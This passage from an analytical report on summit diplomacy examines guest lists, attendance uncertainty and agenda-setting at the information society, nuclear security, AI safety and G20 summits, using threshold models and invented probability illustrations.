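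The rest of the guest list followed the nuclear pattern. The 28 countries that signed included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, none of which was building frontier models. Including them did not increase the declaration's coverage of frontier development, but it made the declaration harder to describe as an agreement among rich countries.

### Seats for companies and civil society

Governments own most of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, but private companies build the most advanced AI models and run much of the internet. A guest list made up only of governments can therefore look complete and still leave out the people who would have to carry out the summit's agreements.

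The information society summit admitted companies and civil society, but mainly as observers. They could attend public meetings and speak in reserved slots. Access was broad enough for more than 11,000 people to attend in Geneva and more than 19,000 in Tunis, but governments made the decisions and could close meetings when drafting became difficult. Two days before the Geneva summit opened, civil society groups, unhappy with the official declaration, adopted their own. Governments could also use accreditation to exclude critics. Human Rights in China, a group based in New York, did not get into the Tunis summit after the Chinese government opposed its admission.

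Outsiders had more influence by helping to draft proposals between the two phases than thousands of them had by attending the summit. The UN Secretary-General appointed a working group of 40 people from governments, companies and civil society to study internet governance, and they all took part on an equal footing. Leaders adopted the group's definition of internet governance and agreed in Tunis to create the forum it had proposed.

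Companies had a much better position at the AI summits because governments needed them. Executives from the main AI laboratories sat with ministers at Bletchley Park, which had only about 150 participants. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments. One was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although China's government did not sign the summit's ministerial statement. A company's commitment can sometimes extend a summit's reach to a country whose government does not sign.

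Civil society did less well at Bletchley. Some academics and campaigners attended, but more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, wrote to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI would affect most. Their complaint resembles the one in Vienna, with the added concern that companies which governments might soon have to regulate had better access to ministers than the people who wanted stricter rules. Later hosts invited more people, and the Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants. Wider attendance answers part of the criticism, though the working group of 2004 and 2005 suggests that who helps to write the text matters more.

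### South Africa and the 2026 G20

The host of a standing group normally chooses only a few extra guests. The United States has shown during its G20 presidency that a host can also remove a member.

The dispute escalated at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which President Donald Trump boycotted. The United States offered to send an embassy official to receive the presidency, but South Africa refused to let President Cyril Ramaphosa hand it to someone so junior. Trump then announced that South Africa would not get an invitation to the next summit and was not "worthy of Membership anywhere", as Fortune (2025) reported.

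In *America Welcomes a New G20*, Secretary of State Rubio (2025) gave a longer justification, accusing South Africa's government of tolerating violence against its Afrikaner minority and ignoring American objections to G20 texts. He also said that South Africa's economy no longer ranked among the twenty largest and that Poland would take "its rightful place" in the group. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026) reports that the South African government calls the allegations misinformation and that experts reject the claims of race-based violence as baseless. The economic test was also applied unevenly, since Argentina kept its seat even though its economy is outside the top twenty too.

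On 4 December 2025 the United States told South Africa that it could not attend any G20 event in the year ahead, from the sherpas' meetings upwards. It also suspended the troika of previous, current and next hosts, which would have included South Africa. South Africa gave these details in a diplomatic note asking the other members to discuss the matter at the first sherpas' meeting, as Fabricius (2025) reports in *SA formally asks fellow G20 members to object to its exclusion*. South Africa's sherpa, Zane Dangor, argued that only a consensus of the members could uninvite one of them.

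The South African Presidency's *President Ramaphosa notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 participation* (2025) says the country is a member "in its own name and right", which is a fair point about custom. But the G20 has no charter under which South Africa could enforce that right, and the host controls accreditation and, as Fortune noted, probably visas.

The other members objected but still attended. All of them sent representatives to the sherpas' meeting in Washington that December, where Poland was the only full guest, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*. Briefly's *G20 Tensions* (2025) cites an anonymous source who said that Germany, China, Britain, France, Canada and Brazil spoke up for South Africa there. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz spoke up for South Africa again in October 2026, but also thanked Trump for inviting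 Spain, the Netherlands and Poland, according to dpa-AFX's *Merz pocht auf Südafrikas Teilnahme am G20-Gipfel* (2026). Five days later, South Africa's ambassador in Washington said that his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

South Africa was still not on the guest list on 8 December 2026, six days before the Miami summit. Neither were the UN secretary-general and the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, a break with long practice, according to Dominican Republic Post's *South Africa, Ukraine, UN* (2026). Trump had invited President Vladimir Putin of Russia, who was expected to send his foreign minister instead.

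The United States has in effect suspended South Africa for a year, and South Africa expects to take its seat again in Britain in 2027. Its absence only slightly reduces the summit's coverage of its technology theme, because South Africa has little of the world's AI computing power. The loss of legitimacy is larger, because the only African country with a seat of its own will be absent, although the African Union still belongs to the group. Future hosts also know that they can leave out a member and that the others will probably still come.

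### Limiting numbers without a closed list

A convener can keep a meeting small without choosing every guest. Matchett prefers an opt-in method, in which the convener publishes a set of principles and any state that subscribes to them may take part. Governments with no interest in the subject stay away, and nobody acts as gatekeeper. She cites the Global Health Security Initiative as an example, but her description better fits the Global Health Security Agenda, which began in 2014 and is open to any willing country.

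Requiring leaders to sign a commitment before they can attend limits numbers only if the commitment is demanding. At the UN's Climate Ambition Summit in September 2023, António Guterres gave speaking slots only to leaders with new and credible plans. Thirty-four countries qualified, but China and the United States, the two largest emitters, did not speak. A demanding entry test can therefore exclude the states whose participation matters most when a summit aims for broad coverage.

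A published threshold avoids that problem. The United States could have invited every state with more than a kilogram of weapons-usable material and let the others join later if they chose. Bulgaria would have known why it was or was not invited. But the convener would have to accept whatever list the threshold produced, and this one would have included North Korea.

Conveners can also divide the meeting, as Britain did at Bletchley Park, into a large group for the general declaration and a small one for technical work. Or they can share the chair. CSIS recommends as a model the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia led together. Russia remained involved in it after it stopped cooperating with the United States on nuclear security elsewhere.

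After a closed summit, its participants can still try to open the work to those who were not invited. Norway did this in June 2018, when it held a conference on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium, the subject of one of the three circulars. It presented the conference as separate from the summits, and its foreign minister assured potential participants that attending would not commit them to everything in the circular.

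## When it is unclear who will come

A leader may accept an invitation and still not come. Governments give provisional answers, change the head of their delegation in the final week, or wait to reply until they know who else is going. Attendance uncertainty, meaning doubt about which states will come and how senior their representatives will be, can weaken a summit's results months before it begins.

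### How doubt affects the preparations

Governments hold back concessions when they aren't sure which leaders will attend. A president may be willing to give up a stock of uranium in front of Obama and forty other leaders, but has less reason to do so in front of their deputies. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) describes how briefing a leader also brought the subject to the attention of senior officials in each government, since a minister could hardly know less about it than the president did. There is much less of this pressure when a leader hasn't decided whether to attend, because the staff have no visit to prepare.

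Leaders also wait to see who else will attend before they commit. A prime minister who flies to a summit that most others skip loses two days and may look unimportant at home. Each government therefore has a reason to answer late, and the host can't tell whether a government that hasn't answered is reluctant to come or is waiting for others to decide.

When attendance is uncertain, officials draft the summit's text to suit the leader least committed to coming. Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, notes that leaders usually prefer meetings whose outcome is assured. A host who wants a hesitant leader to come will be tempted to remove anything from the draft that might embarrass that leader, who can then have more influence over the text than governments that accepted months earlier. If the leader stays away, the host may be left with the weaker text, because reopening it would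 upset the other governments.

When a leader sends somebody else, that person usually comes with instructions. An ambassador can read out a statement and approve a text that officials at home have already cleared, but can't trade a concession on money for one on inspections without consulting them. If many delegations are in this position, the leaders who did come can't change much either, since every delegation must agree to a new sentence.

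### Two illustrations

The numbers in both illustrations are invented. The first adapts a model from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978). The model covers decisions such as joining a riot or a strike, where each person's choice depends on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does.

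Suppose a host invites ten leaders. The first will come whatever the others do, the second if at least one other comes, the third if at least two others come, and so on up to the tenth, who will come only if all nine others do. The first leader accepts, so the second does too. The third then accepts because two others are coming, and this continues until all ten have accepted.

If the second leader's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first leader still accepts, but nobody else is willing to come with only one other guest, so the other nine stay at home. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Macy and Evtushenko explain in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest in a group to how that interest is distributed.

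In Granovetter's notation, *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share who have joined by round *t*. The share in the next round is then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the process ends when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first version of the example, that happens only when everyone has joined. In the second it happens at one leader in ten.

Granovetter's warning about such results also applies to press coverage of summits. Reporters would describe the second case as a snub by nine leaders, although all nine would have come if one more had accepted early. Turnout alone is therefore poor evidence of what leaders think of a summit's subject.

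The same reasoning applies to cancellations, which Granovetter's simple version does not include. If all ten leaders in the original example have accepted and the one with threshold 5 falls ill, the leader who needs nine others sees only eight and withdraws. The leaders with thresholds 8, 7 and 6 then withdraw in turn, so the host loses five guests because of one illness. Real leaders care about who is coming as well as how many, so a cancellation by the American president would matter more than most.

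In the second illustration, a deal needs two powers, each 70% likely to attend and, if present, 50% likely to agree. If these chances are independent, each power has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of attending and agreeing, and the chance that both powers do is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%.

| Assumption about attendance | Chance that both attend | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 49% | 12% |
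| Either both come or neither does | 70% | 18% |
| Both are certain to come | 100% | 25% |

Doubt about attendance lowers the chance of a deal from one in four to about one in eight. A government that has to argue with its own ministries for months to prepare a concession may decide that the effort isn't worthwhile at those odds, and that decision makes a deal even less likely.

The host should work on making the powers more willing to agree as well as on getting them to come. Raising each power's chance of coming from 70% to 90% increases the chance of a deal to 20%. Raising each power's chance of agreeing from 50% to 70%, with attendance still at 70%, increases it to 24%.

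### Turnout at past summits

Leaders' attendance has varied widely, and for several summits no reliable count of leaders exists.

| Meeting | Leaders present | Notable absences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information society, Geneva, 2003 | 35 on the speakers' list | Leaders of seven of the G8 countries | Two hard questions put off to Tunis |
| Information society, Tunis, 2005 | 46, including crown princes and vice-presidents | Most Western leaders | Agreement on an internet forum without powers |
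| Nuclear security, Washington, 2010 | 37 or 38 of 47 | Israel's prime minister | Communiqué by consensus |
| Nuclear security, Seoul, 2012 | No firm count; 53 states | Prime ministers of Britain and Israel | Communiqué by consensus |
| Nuclear security, The Hague, 2014 | About 33 of 53 | Russia's president | Communiqué by consensus; stronger pledge by 35 states |
| Nuclear security, Washington, 2016 | No firm count; 52 states | Russia, which sent nobody | Communiqué by consensus |
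| AI, Bletchley Park, 2023 | Few; Italy's was the only visiting G7 leader | Leaders of the United States, France, Germany and Canada | Declaration by 28 states |
| AI, Seoul, 2024 | Leaders' session of 10 states, by video | China | Declaration by the 10 states and the EU |
| AI, Paris, 2025 | No firm count | Leaders of the United States, China and Britain | Statement by about 60 states |
| G20, Johannesburg, 2025 | 14 of 21 members | United States, which sent nobody; leaders of China and Russia | Declaration without the United States |
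| AI, New Delhi, 2026 | About 20 | Leaders of the United States, China and Britain | Declaration by more than 80 states |

Most of these meetings produced a text whoever came. The harder question is whether a better turnout would have produced a stronger one.

### Geneva and the missing rich countries

Geneva is the best case for measuring how often leaders keep their promises to attend. Of the 56 leaders whom ITU had announced a month earlier, 31 appear on ITU's *List of Speakers in the General Debate* (2003). Nineteen of their countries had a lower-ranking speaker instead, and six are not on the list. Estonia and Uganda sent their leaders without having promised to. With the leaders of the two host countries, that makes 35 heads of state or government, although a few others may have attended without speaking.

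Press counts at the time were mostly higher. Agence Europe (2003) put the number at around 40, and Dawn's *Western leaders under fire at Geneva moot*, a Reuters report, put it at 60.

Rich countries were scarce from the start. By a rough count, they made up ten of the 56, and five of those ten, including Andorra and Liechtenstein, sent their leaders. France was the only G8 member represented by its head of government. Swissinfo's *Summit leaders put spotlight on human rights* reports that the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, cancelled at the last minute because of pressing business at home. A junior minister from the economics ministry spoke for Germany instead, and President George W. Bush's science adviser spoke for the United States.

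African governments came to Geneva wanting a Digital Solidarity Fund to help pay for networks in poorer countries, but rich countries opposed it. The plan of action, published in ITU's official report of the summit, set up a task force to review existing sources of finance by the end of 2004. States would consider whether a voluntary fund was feasible only after that review. States also passed the dispute over control of the internet to a working group.

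This fits the account of what low-ranking delegations can do, since neither a science adviser nor an ambassador could have promised new money. But the absences probably didn't decide the outcome, because negotiators had settled all their remaining differences the day before the opening. The text would have been finished even if every G8 leader had come. The outcome may also have contributed to the absences, since rich-country leaders had little reason to travel once their officials had kept the fund out of the text.

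The summit's organisers responded to the poor turnout in two ways. Shashi Tharoor, a senior UN official, told the absent leaders that they had missed an opportunity. A spokesman for the Swiss secretariat said the real measure was how many countries committed to the results, whoever represented them. That measure is reasonable for a declaration of principles but weaker for a fund, which needs contributions from wealthy countries.

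### A late withdrawal and an early one

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, withdrew from the 2010 nuclear summit a few days before it opened. According to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, he had learned that Egypt, Turkey and other countries planned to demand that Israel sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would require Israel to give up the nuclear arsenal that most governments assume it has. RNZ's *Israel PM cancels US nuclear summit trip* (2010) reports that Dan Meridor, the minister for intelligence and atomic energy, took his place.

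Netanyahu's withdrawal had no visible effect on the communiqué, which Israel and the other states approved by consensus. It came too late to change a text that officials had spent months preparing, and Israel still had a delegation at the summit. The main loss was Netanyahu's own participation, which would have been the first by an Israeli leader at such a meeting.

Russia gave far more notice before the 2016 summit. Its representation had already declined. Dmitry Medvedev went to the first two summits and Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, went to the third, as the Russian scholar Alexey Arbatov recalled in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016). In October 2014, Russia was the only one of the 53 participants to skip the first planning meeting for the 2016 summit, according to *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* (Reif and Horner, 2014).

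Russia objected mainly to how the summit's plans were drafted. The organisers had proposed five working groups to write plans for the bodies that would take over the summits' work, and Russia complained that the groups had limited membership and that earlier hosts had a privileged role. *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* (Reif and Horner, 2016) reports that President Vladimir Putin said after the summit that the organisers had invited Russia to help draft only one of the five plans. Arbatov puts more emphasis on the worsening of relations over Ukraine, after which he thinks Russia no longer wanted to follow Obama's rules. Both explanations could be true, but if Arbatov is right, a fairer drafting procedure might not have been enough to persuade Russia to attend.

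The organisers had about 17 months to plan around Russia's probable absence, and they got a consensus communiqué. But Bunn (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, found no firm new commitments in it and thought the five action plans added little to what the institutions were already doing. American officials had wanted the text to say that leaders could not delegate their responsibility for nuclear security. Tobey reports that after negotiations with other governments, only a bland line about being "conscious of our responsibility" remained. Russia took no part in the summit, so at least some of the caution must have come from other governments.

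The loss of coverage was more serious, because Russia has the world's largest stock of nuclear material. Tobey calls its absence a severe blow. The Arms Control Association's *Russia’s Absence Should Not Be Focal Point of Summit* (2016) is less gloomy. It points out that months after pulling out of the summit, Russia helped to remove the last highly enriched uranium from Uzbekistan in September 2015 and was still co-chair of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. Practical work abroad did continue, but cooperation with the United States on the much larger stocks inside Russia had mostly ended.

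### Uncertainty at Bletchley Park

Britain's difficulty in 2023 was that attendance at its AI summit remained uncertain almost until the opening. Eleven days beforehand, Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that the American, German and Canadian leaders would stay away and that the French and Japanese leaders had not decided. The Institute for Government (2023), a London research organisation, noted that Vice-President Kamala Harris confirmed only in the week before the summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had still not confirmed by then.

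Two days before the AI safety summit opened, Sunak's spokesman could not give reporters an updated guest list and denied that world leaders were snubbing it, according to LBC's *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders*. The list the government eventually published included 27 governments but did not name individual attendees, according to The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI safety summit* (2023).

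Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only visiting G7 leader. The group photograph in The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) shows Australia's deputy prime minister and ministers standing in for the leaders of France and Germany. Von der Leyen and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also came.

Malay Mail (2023) says Britain had reportedly scaled back ideas such as a new regulatory body because others seemed unenthusiastic. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing a host reduce its proposals before the leaders arrive. The evidence is weak, though, and governments that disliked a new regulator would probably have opposed it even if their leaders had promised to come.

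Uncertainty about attendance did little harm to the Bletchley Declaration, because Britain published it on the first day, before the leaders met, and it didn't depend on anything they might decide. The Institute for Government later concluded in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak could be satisfied, but that other governments had humoured Britain's hopes of leadership as much as embraced them. A broad text with modest demands can survive a weak turnout, which is one reason hosts who are worried about attendance write such texts.

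### A boycott in Johannesburg

The United States sent nobody to the G20 summit in November 2025, and South African officials said it had also pressed them not to adopt a declaration in its absence, according to *G20 adopts declaration despite US boycott* (Sasipornkarn, 2025).

The G20 Research Group (2025), at the University of Toronto, says that the boycott led directly to the absence of Javier Milei, Argentina's president and an ally of Trump. The leaders of China, Russia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia also stayed away, and Indonesia's president dropped out at the last minute. Most of them had reasons other than the boycott. Putin presumably feared arrest, because South Africa belongs to the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for him, as PISM's *The G20 Summit in South Africa* explains. Kirton's *A Substantial Success at the 2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit* (2025) reports that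 only 67% of members sent their leaders, the lowest share in the G20's history.

Semafor reports that envoys from the other G20 members completed a draft declaration on the Friday before the summit without American involvement, which the Trump administration called "shameful". Some envoys argued that there could be no consensus if the United States objected. Others, especially Europeans, replied that abandoning the declaration would let Washington dictate the outcome from outside, according to International Business Times UK's *G20 Leaders Defy Trump Boycott as Ramaphosa Secures Landmark Johannesburg Declaration*.

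The leaders adopted the declaration at the start of their first session, instead of at the end as usual, which left no time for a late American campaign against it. OPB's *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence* (2025) notes that it included passages on climate change, gender equality and the debts of poorer countries, all of which the Trump administration disliked. Argentina's foreign minister said that his country could not endorse the declaration, so Kirton's description of it as the consensus of all the members present is a little generous.

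Sending lower-ranking officials did not prevent agreement here. The G20 Research Group (2025) records that Mexico sent its finance minister and Russia a deputy chief of staff from Putin's office. Neither needed any discretion to accept the text, because their governments had already approved it.

### Attending without agreeing

A government that attends a summit may still decline to sign its statement. Vice-President JD Vance led the American delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and gave a speech warning against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. More than 100 countries had sent representatives, and about 60 signed, including France, India and China.

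Britain refused to sign the summit statement in Paris. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain did sign separate agreements there on sustainability and cybersecurity, so a host that had offered only the statement would have secured no agreement from Britain.

A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, Britain and China, though none of those three had sent its leader. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation, which was less senior than the one in Paris. He told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but his government could still endorse a declaration built around voluntary, non-binding initiatives.

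The United States refused one text when its vice-president attended and accepted another when an adviser did, so the content of the text mattered more than the rank of the representative. The higher number of endorsements in New Delhi doesn't make that summit more successful, because a government gives up very little when it endorses a list of voluntary projects.

### Can an absence help?

The Johannesburg case supports an argument against much of the above, that a host can sometimes benefit when a determined objector stays away. If every participant has a veto, an absent objector can't use one. The other members adopted language on climate change that an American delegation would almost certainly have blocked.

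In the second illustration, the summit needs only the consent of those present. Each of the two powers has a 30% chance of staying away and a 35% chance of attending and agreeing, so there is a 65% chance that it does not block a text. The chance that neither power blocks the text is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, compared with 25% if both were certain to attend. Doubtful attendance therefore makes a communiqué more likely, but it lowers the chance of a text that both powers support from 25% to about 12%.

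Which of these figures matters depends on the task. Without the United States, the G20 members could restate their own views on debt, but they could not commit the world's second-largest emitter to anything on climate. The text they agreed was non-binding, and the US government had rejected it in advance. A nuclear agreement without Russia has a similar gap. An AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out much of the computing power it was meant to cover.

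The 2016 nuclear summit also weakens the argument, because the communiqué remained cautious after Russia left. An absence helps only when the missing state was the main obstacle. It can also help the missing state's rival. Semafor quotes an analyst who thought China's premier, Li Qiang, "took full advantage" of the American boycott in Johannesburg.

House gifts and gift baskets are a way to get round an objector with fewer drawbacks, and *Nuclear Disarmament Summits* (Davenport, 2024) recommends them for disarmament talks too. At the Hague summit, 35 states promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia attended and did not join the pledge, but it could not veto it.

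### What hosts can do

In the first illustration, the host needs only one more early confirmation. If any of the nine reluctant leaders agrees to come unconditionally, two leaders will be coming. That is enough for those with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow. In practice, the best candidate is a leader whom others want to meet, as Obama was in 2010. Tobey cites Pew Research Center surveys in 24 countries in which confidence in the American president rose by an average of more than 38 percentage points between 2008 and 2009.

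A host can publish confirmations to encourage other leaders to attend, but after ITU's experience in Geneva it should be cautious about relying on its own list. An announcement by a leader's office is probably harder to reverse, because the leader rather than the host would have to explain a cancellation.

Visits and private calls can also reveal why a government is hesitating. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, held long talks with Putin shortly before the 2016 summit but failed to persuade him to come, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Nuclear Security and Arms Control Are Non-Issues for Russia* (2016). By then the action plans were nearly complete. If anything could have changed Putin's mind, it was probably a larger part in drafting them, offered in late 2014, when officials were still negotiating how the working groups would operate. On the day the summit ended, Lavrov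 was still complaining of unequal rights in preparing the documents, TASS's *Washington Nuclear Security Summit is last in that format* (2016) reports.

Meeting by video makes it easier for leaders to attend. South Korea and Britain held the leaders' session of the 2024 AI summit online, so no leader had to travel. Video suits a short meeting to approve a finished declaration, but it works poorly when the host hopes leaders will bargain privately, because they can leave the call as soon as they have spoken.

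Hosts can also agree rules on rank in advance. In Geneva most heads of state and government spoke before ministers, and ministers before ambassadors, which gave governments a mild reason to send someone senior. Britain's ambassador spoke 25th on the final morning. A more useful rule would require each state to name its head of delegation by a fixed date and say whether that person may approve changes to the text. Officials would then know which questions they had to settle beforehand. Governments that have not agreed on rank can end up in a dispute, as when South Africa refused to hand the G20 presidency to a junior embassy official.

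Finally, the text should be able to survive a withdrawal. Officials can finish it before the opening, as they did in Geneva, or leaders can adopt it in the first session. Pledges that benefit the states making them are the safest. Tobey points out that a country that guards its uranium better is safer even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas one that cuts its weapons or emissions alone may fall behind its rivals. Where acting alone carries that risk, governments can make their pledges conditional on a named rival joining.

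A host can also let states sign pledges later. Jordan, China and India joined the Hague pledge after the 2014 summit, bringing the number of participating states to 38.

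## Settling the agenda before leaders arrive, and what happens when it changes

Leaders deciding whether to travel want to know what they will be asked to do at the meeting. Officials spend several months settling which subjects the leaders will discuss and which text they will approve. Sherpas from about fifty invited governments did this work for the nuclear security summits, while a preparatory committee open to every UN member state did it for the information society summit.

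### The sherpa method

Preparations for the nuclear summits ran on two levels. Holgate recalls that the sherpas handled matters such as speaking order and seating. A sherpa could promise that a president would accept a seating plan, which a protocol office could only draw up, and this kept arguments about status out of the leaders' short time together.

Holgate led the meetings of the sous-sherpas, the sherpas' deputies, who negotiated the communiqué and collected pledges. They kept these tasks separate so that a dispute over the communiqué's wording couldn't delay a country's offer to give up its uranium.

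The sous-sherpas also attended briefings on nuclear terrorism and what governments could do about it. A government that thinks terrorists could never build a bomb has little reason to pay for better locks on a research reactor, regardless of the communiqué. Gill lists the lack of a common view of the threat among the major challenges of 2010. He thinks the sherpas' meetings helped by involving more people in each government and spreading good practice between countries. The effect may not have lasted. Holgate writes that the gap between North and South over the threat "may have closed slightly" during the summits and has widened since.

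This method suits a group small enough to settle things by phone between meetings. Its weakness is that few people see the draft. Governments outside the group can't object until the text is finished, and those inside may still feel left out, as Russia did before the 2016 summit.

### The preparatory-committee method

Officials in a preparatory committee put disputed wording in square brackets, sometimes with rival versions side by side. The text is ready when they have removed the last brackets. The World Summit on the Information Society needed two rounds of these negotiations, one for each phase.

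| Dates | Meeting | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 July 2002 | First session, Geneva | Delegates dealt mostly with procedure |
| 17–28 February 2003 | Second session, Geneva | Delegates examined draft texts |
| 15–26 September 2003 | Third session, Geneva | Many passages still in brackets |
| 10–14 November 2003 | Third session resumed, Geneva | No agreement on security, internet governance or finance |
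| 5–6 December 2003 | Talks led by Switzerland, Geneva | Most brackets gone from the declaration, except on funding |
| 24–26 June 2004 | First session of the second phase, Hammamet | Preparations for Tunis began |
| 17–25 February 2005 | Second session, Geneva | Compromise on finance |
| 19–30 September 2005 | Third session, Geneva | No agreement on internet governance |
| 13–15 November 2005 | Third session resumed, Tunis | Deal on the eve of the summit |

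The drafting started slowly. ITU (2003) records that Switzerland organised and paid for an informal drafting meeting at Glion, which produced a proposed orientation document in time for the second session. At that session, delegates spent three days on round tables and contributions from "visionaries" before a subcommittee under Yasuaki Nogawa, a Japanese ambassador, turned to the drafts.

By September the work was split among many groups. ITU's *Complexity Grows as Conference Enters Full Swing* (2003) describes a subcommittee, a working group for the declaration and a group of "friends of the chairman" for the action plan. Seven smaller groups were working on parts of the declaration, and nine more had just started on parts of the plan. A large foreign ministry could send somebody to each group, but a delegation of two or three people had to choose among them. This made it harder for small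 states to take part, even though the committee was in principle open to all.

A subject could also return after delegates thought they had settled it. The Register (2003) reported that several delegations unexpectedly raised internet governance again on the last afternoon of the September session. The committee suspended its session that day, 75 days before the summit was due to open, and accepted the drafts only as a basis for more negotiation. It had to add a week in November, for which no fellowships were available, according to Isis International's *PrepCom3 to reconvene from 10-14 November 2003 no fellowships available* (2003). Extra sessions like this are harder on delegates who can't easily pay the fare.

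### Names, addresses and money

Two disputes caused most of the trouble. The first was over the system that computers use to find websites, which relies on a master list matching each site's name, such as one ending in .com, to a numerical address. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinated this system under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, which gave the American government a say over the list that no other government had.

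Delegates who disagreed about internet governance were often discussing different issues. Some meant the management of resources such as domain names. CircleID's *IGF WSIS 10 WIC three world conferences for one internet* (2015) recounts that China wanted governments to take the lead through an intergovernmental arrangement, while the United States wanted to leave management to the private sector and praised ICANN as a model. According to APC, a network of civil society groups, many participants thought that no single state should control these resources. Others used "internet governance" to cover what travels over the network, including spam, viruses, fraud and child pornography, and some states wanted rules on "harmful" content that could have been used against political critics.

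The other dispute was over the Digital Solidarity Fund, which Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, had proposed. In November 2003 Japan and the European Union were still resisting any mention of it, according to Isis International's *Major conflicts persist at PrepCom 3A CSOs drafting alternative documents*.

The sums were fairly small. Isis International's *Digital Solidarity Fund on hold till 2005* cites an ITU estimate that connecting the 1.5 million villages without a telephone would cost $1.1 billion, or about $730 each. Adding internet access would raise the total to $6.3 billion. ITU put these amounts at less than 1% of the world's revenue from fixed telephone lines, or 3% of all investment in information technology. The resistance was probably more to a new fund that could make aid expected than to the price.

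When the November session ended, ITU listed internet governance, finance, network security and privacy among the questions still open. Swiss officials took over the negotiations, and on 5 and 6 December they settled most of the disputed passages in the declaration, but not those on funding. Summit spokeswoman Francine Lambert told the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian that "nothing is approved until everything is approved".

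That rule is common in such talks, and it makes hard subjects dangerous to easy ones. Suppose a text has twenty ordinary passages, each with a 99% chance of agreement, and two hard ones with a 30% chance each. If the chances are independent, all 22 passages succeed only about 7% of the time. Taking out the two hard ones raises the figure to 82%. (The numbers are invented.)

The rule exists because governments can sometimes trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. When they can, the chances of agreement on each subject aren't independent, and a longer agenda helps. Governments had little scope for such trades in Geneva, because the United States would have had to give ground on the internet and Europe and Japan would have had to provide money, while the poorer countries had few concessions to offer in return.

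### What the working groups did

The negotiators kept both subjects in the Geneva texts but removed the decisions. On finance, the plan of action set up the task force described earlier. There was "no consensus" on the fund as the summit opened, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fund to finance African ICTs is put on ice* (2003). On the internet, leaders declared that its international management should be multilateral, transparent and democratic, and involve governments, companies and civil society. China and the United States could both accept this wording because each could read its own position into it.

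Leaders then asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up the Working Group on Internet Governance. The group had to define internet governance, identify the policy questions, and work out what governments, companies and others should each do. According to an ITU note on the mandate, the group's report was due in time for "appropriate action" in Tunis. This gave the governments that had lost the argument in Geneva a date when they could resume it.

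Forming the group took most of a year. WGIG's *Background Report* lists consultations from February to September 2004 in Geneva, New York, Cairo, Barcelona, Hammamet, Kuala Lumpur and Busan. Annan named the forty members that November, and they reported in July 2005.

Their report changed the Tunis negotiations in two ways. Its definition covered both the naming system and the use of the network, so governments could discuss spam or the cost of connections without first settling who controlled ICANN. It also separated a question that divided the members from one on which they could agree. They offered four models for overseeing the naming system, from a new council of governments to almost no change, but jointly recommended a forum where everyone could discuss internet policy.

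Nitin Desai, who chaired the group, calls it "an experiment that worked" in *Reforming Internet Governance*, a book by its members, and cites the compliments its report received in the preparatory committee. As chairman, he might be expected to say so, and the dispute continued despite the compliments. Information Today reported that internet governance was still the most contentious subject when the committee met in September 2005, and that delegates worked through ten days and nights. Late in the session the European Union, which had been closer to the American position, proposed that governments share responsibility for the principles behind the naming system, but the United States refused.

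The two sides agreed in Tunis the night before the summit opened. ICANN and the American role stayed as they were. In return, the text recognised that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance and promised "enhanced cooperation" among them, a term it did not define. It also created the Internet Governance Forum, which still meets. The critics got much less than they had asked for, but the forum gave them a result to show at home. It was ready for leaders to adopt because the working group had already designed it.

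Using a working group achieved less on funding, because such a group can agree on wording or design a cheap institution but can't make governments pay. By February 2005 governments were close to accepting a compromise between Ghana and the European Union, according to ALAI's *Report from Geneva WSIS 2 Prepcom* (2005). The compromise "welcomed" a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund that local governments, led by Geneva and Lyon, had set up without waiting for states. Leaders in Tunis also welcomed the fund but promised it no money.

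### Narrow and broad agendas

An agenda with few subjects is easier to finish, but it gives governments that care mainly about another subject less reason to come, or to help afterwards. At the nuclear summits, that other subject was disarmament. Many non-aligned governments saw a meeting that asked small countries to give up their reactor fuel while the nuclear-armed states kept their arsenals. Holgate complains that some of them regard nuclear security as "a favor they do for the West", as one would expect if disarmament was never up for negotiation.

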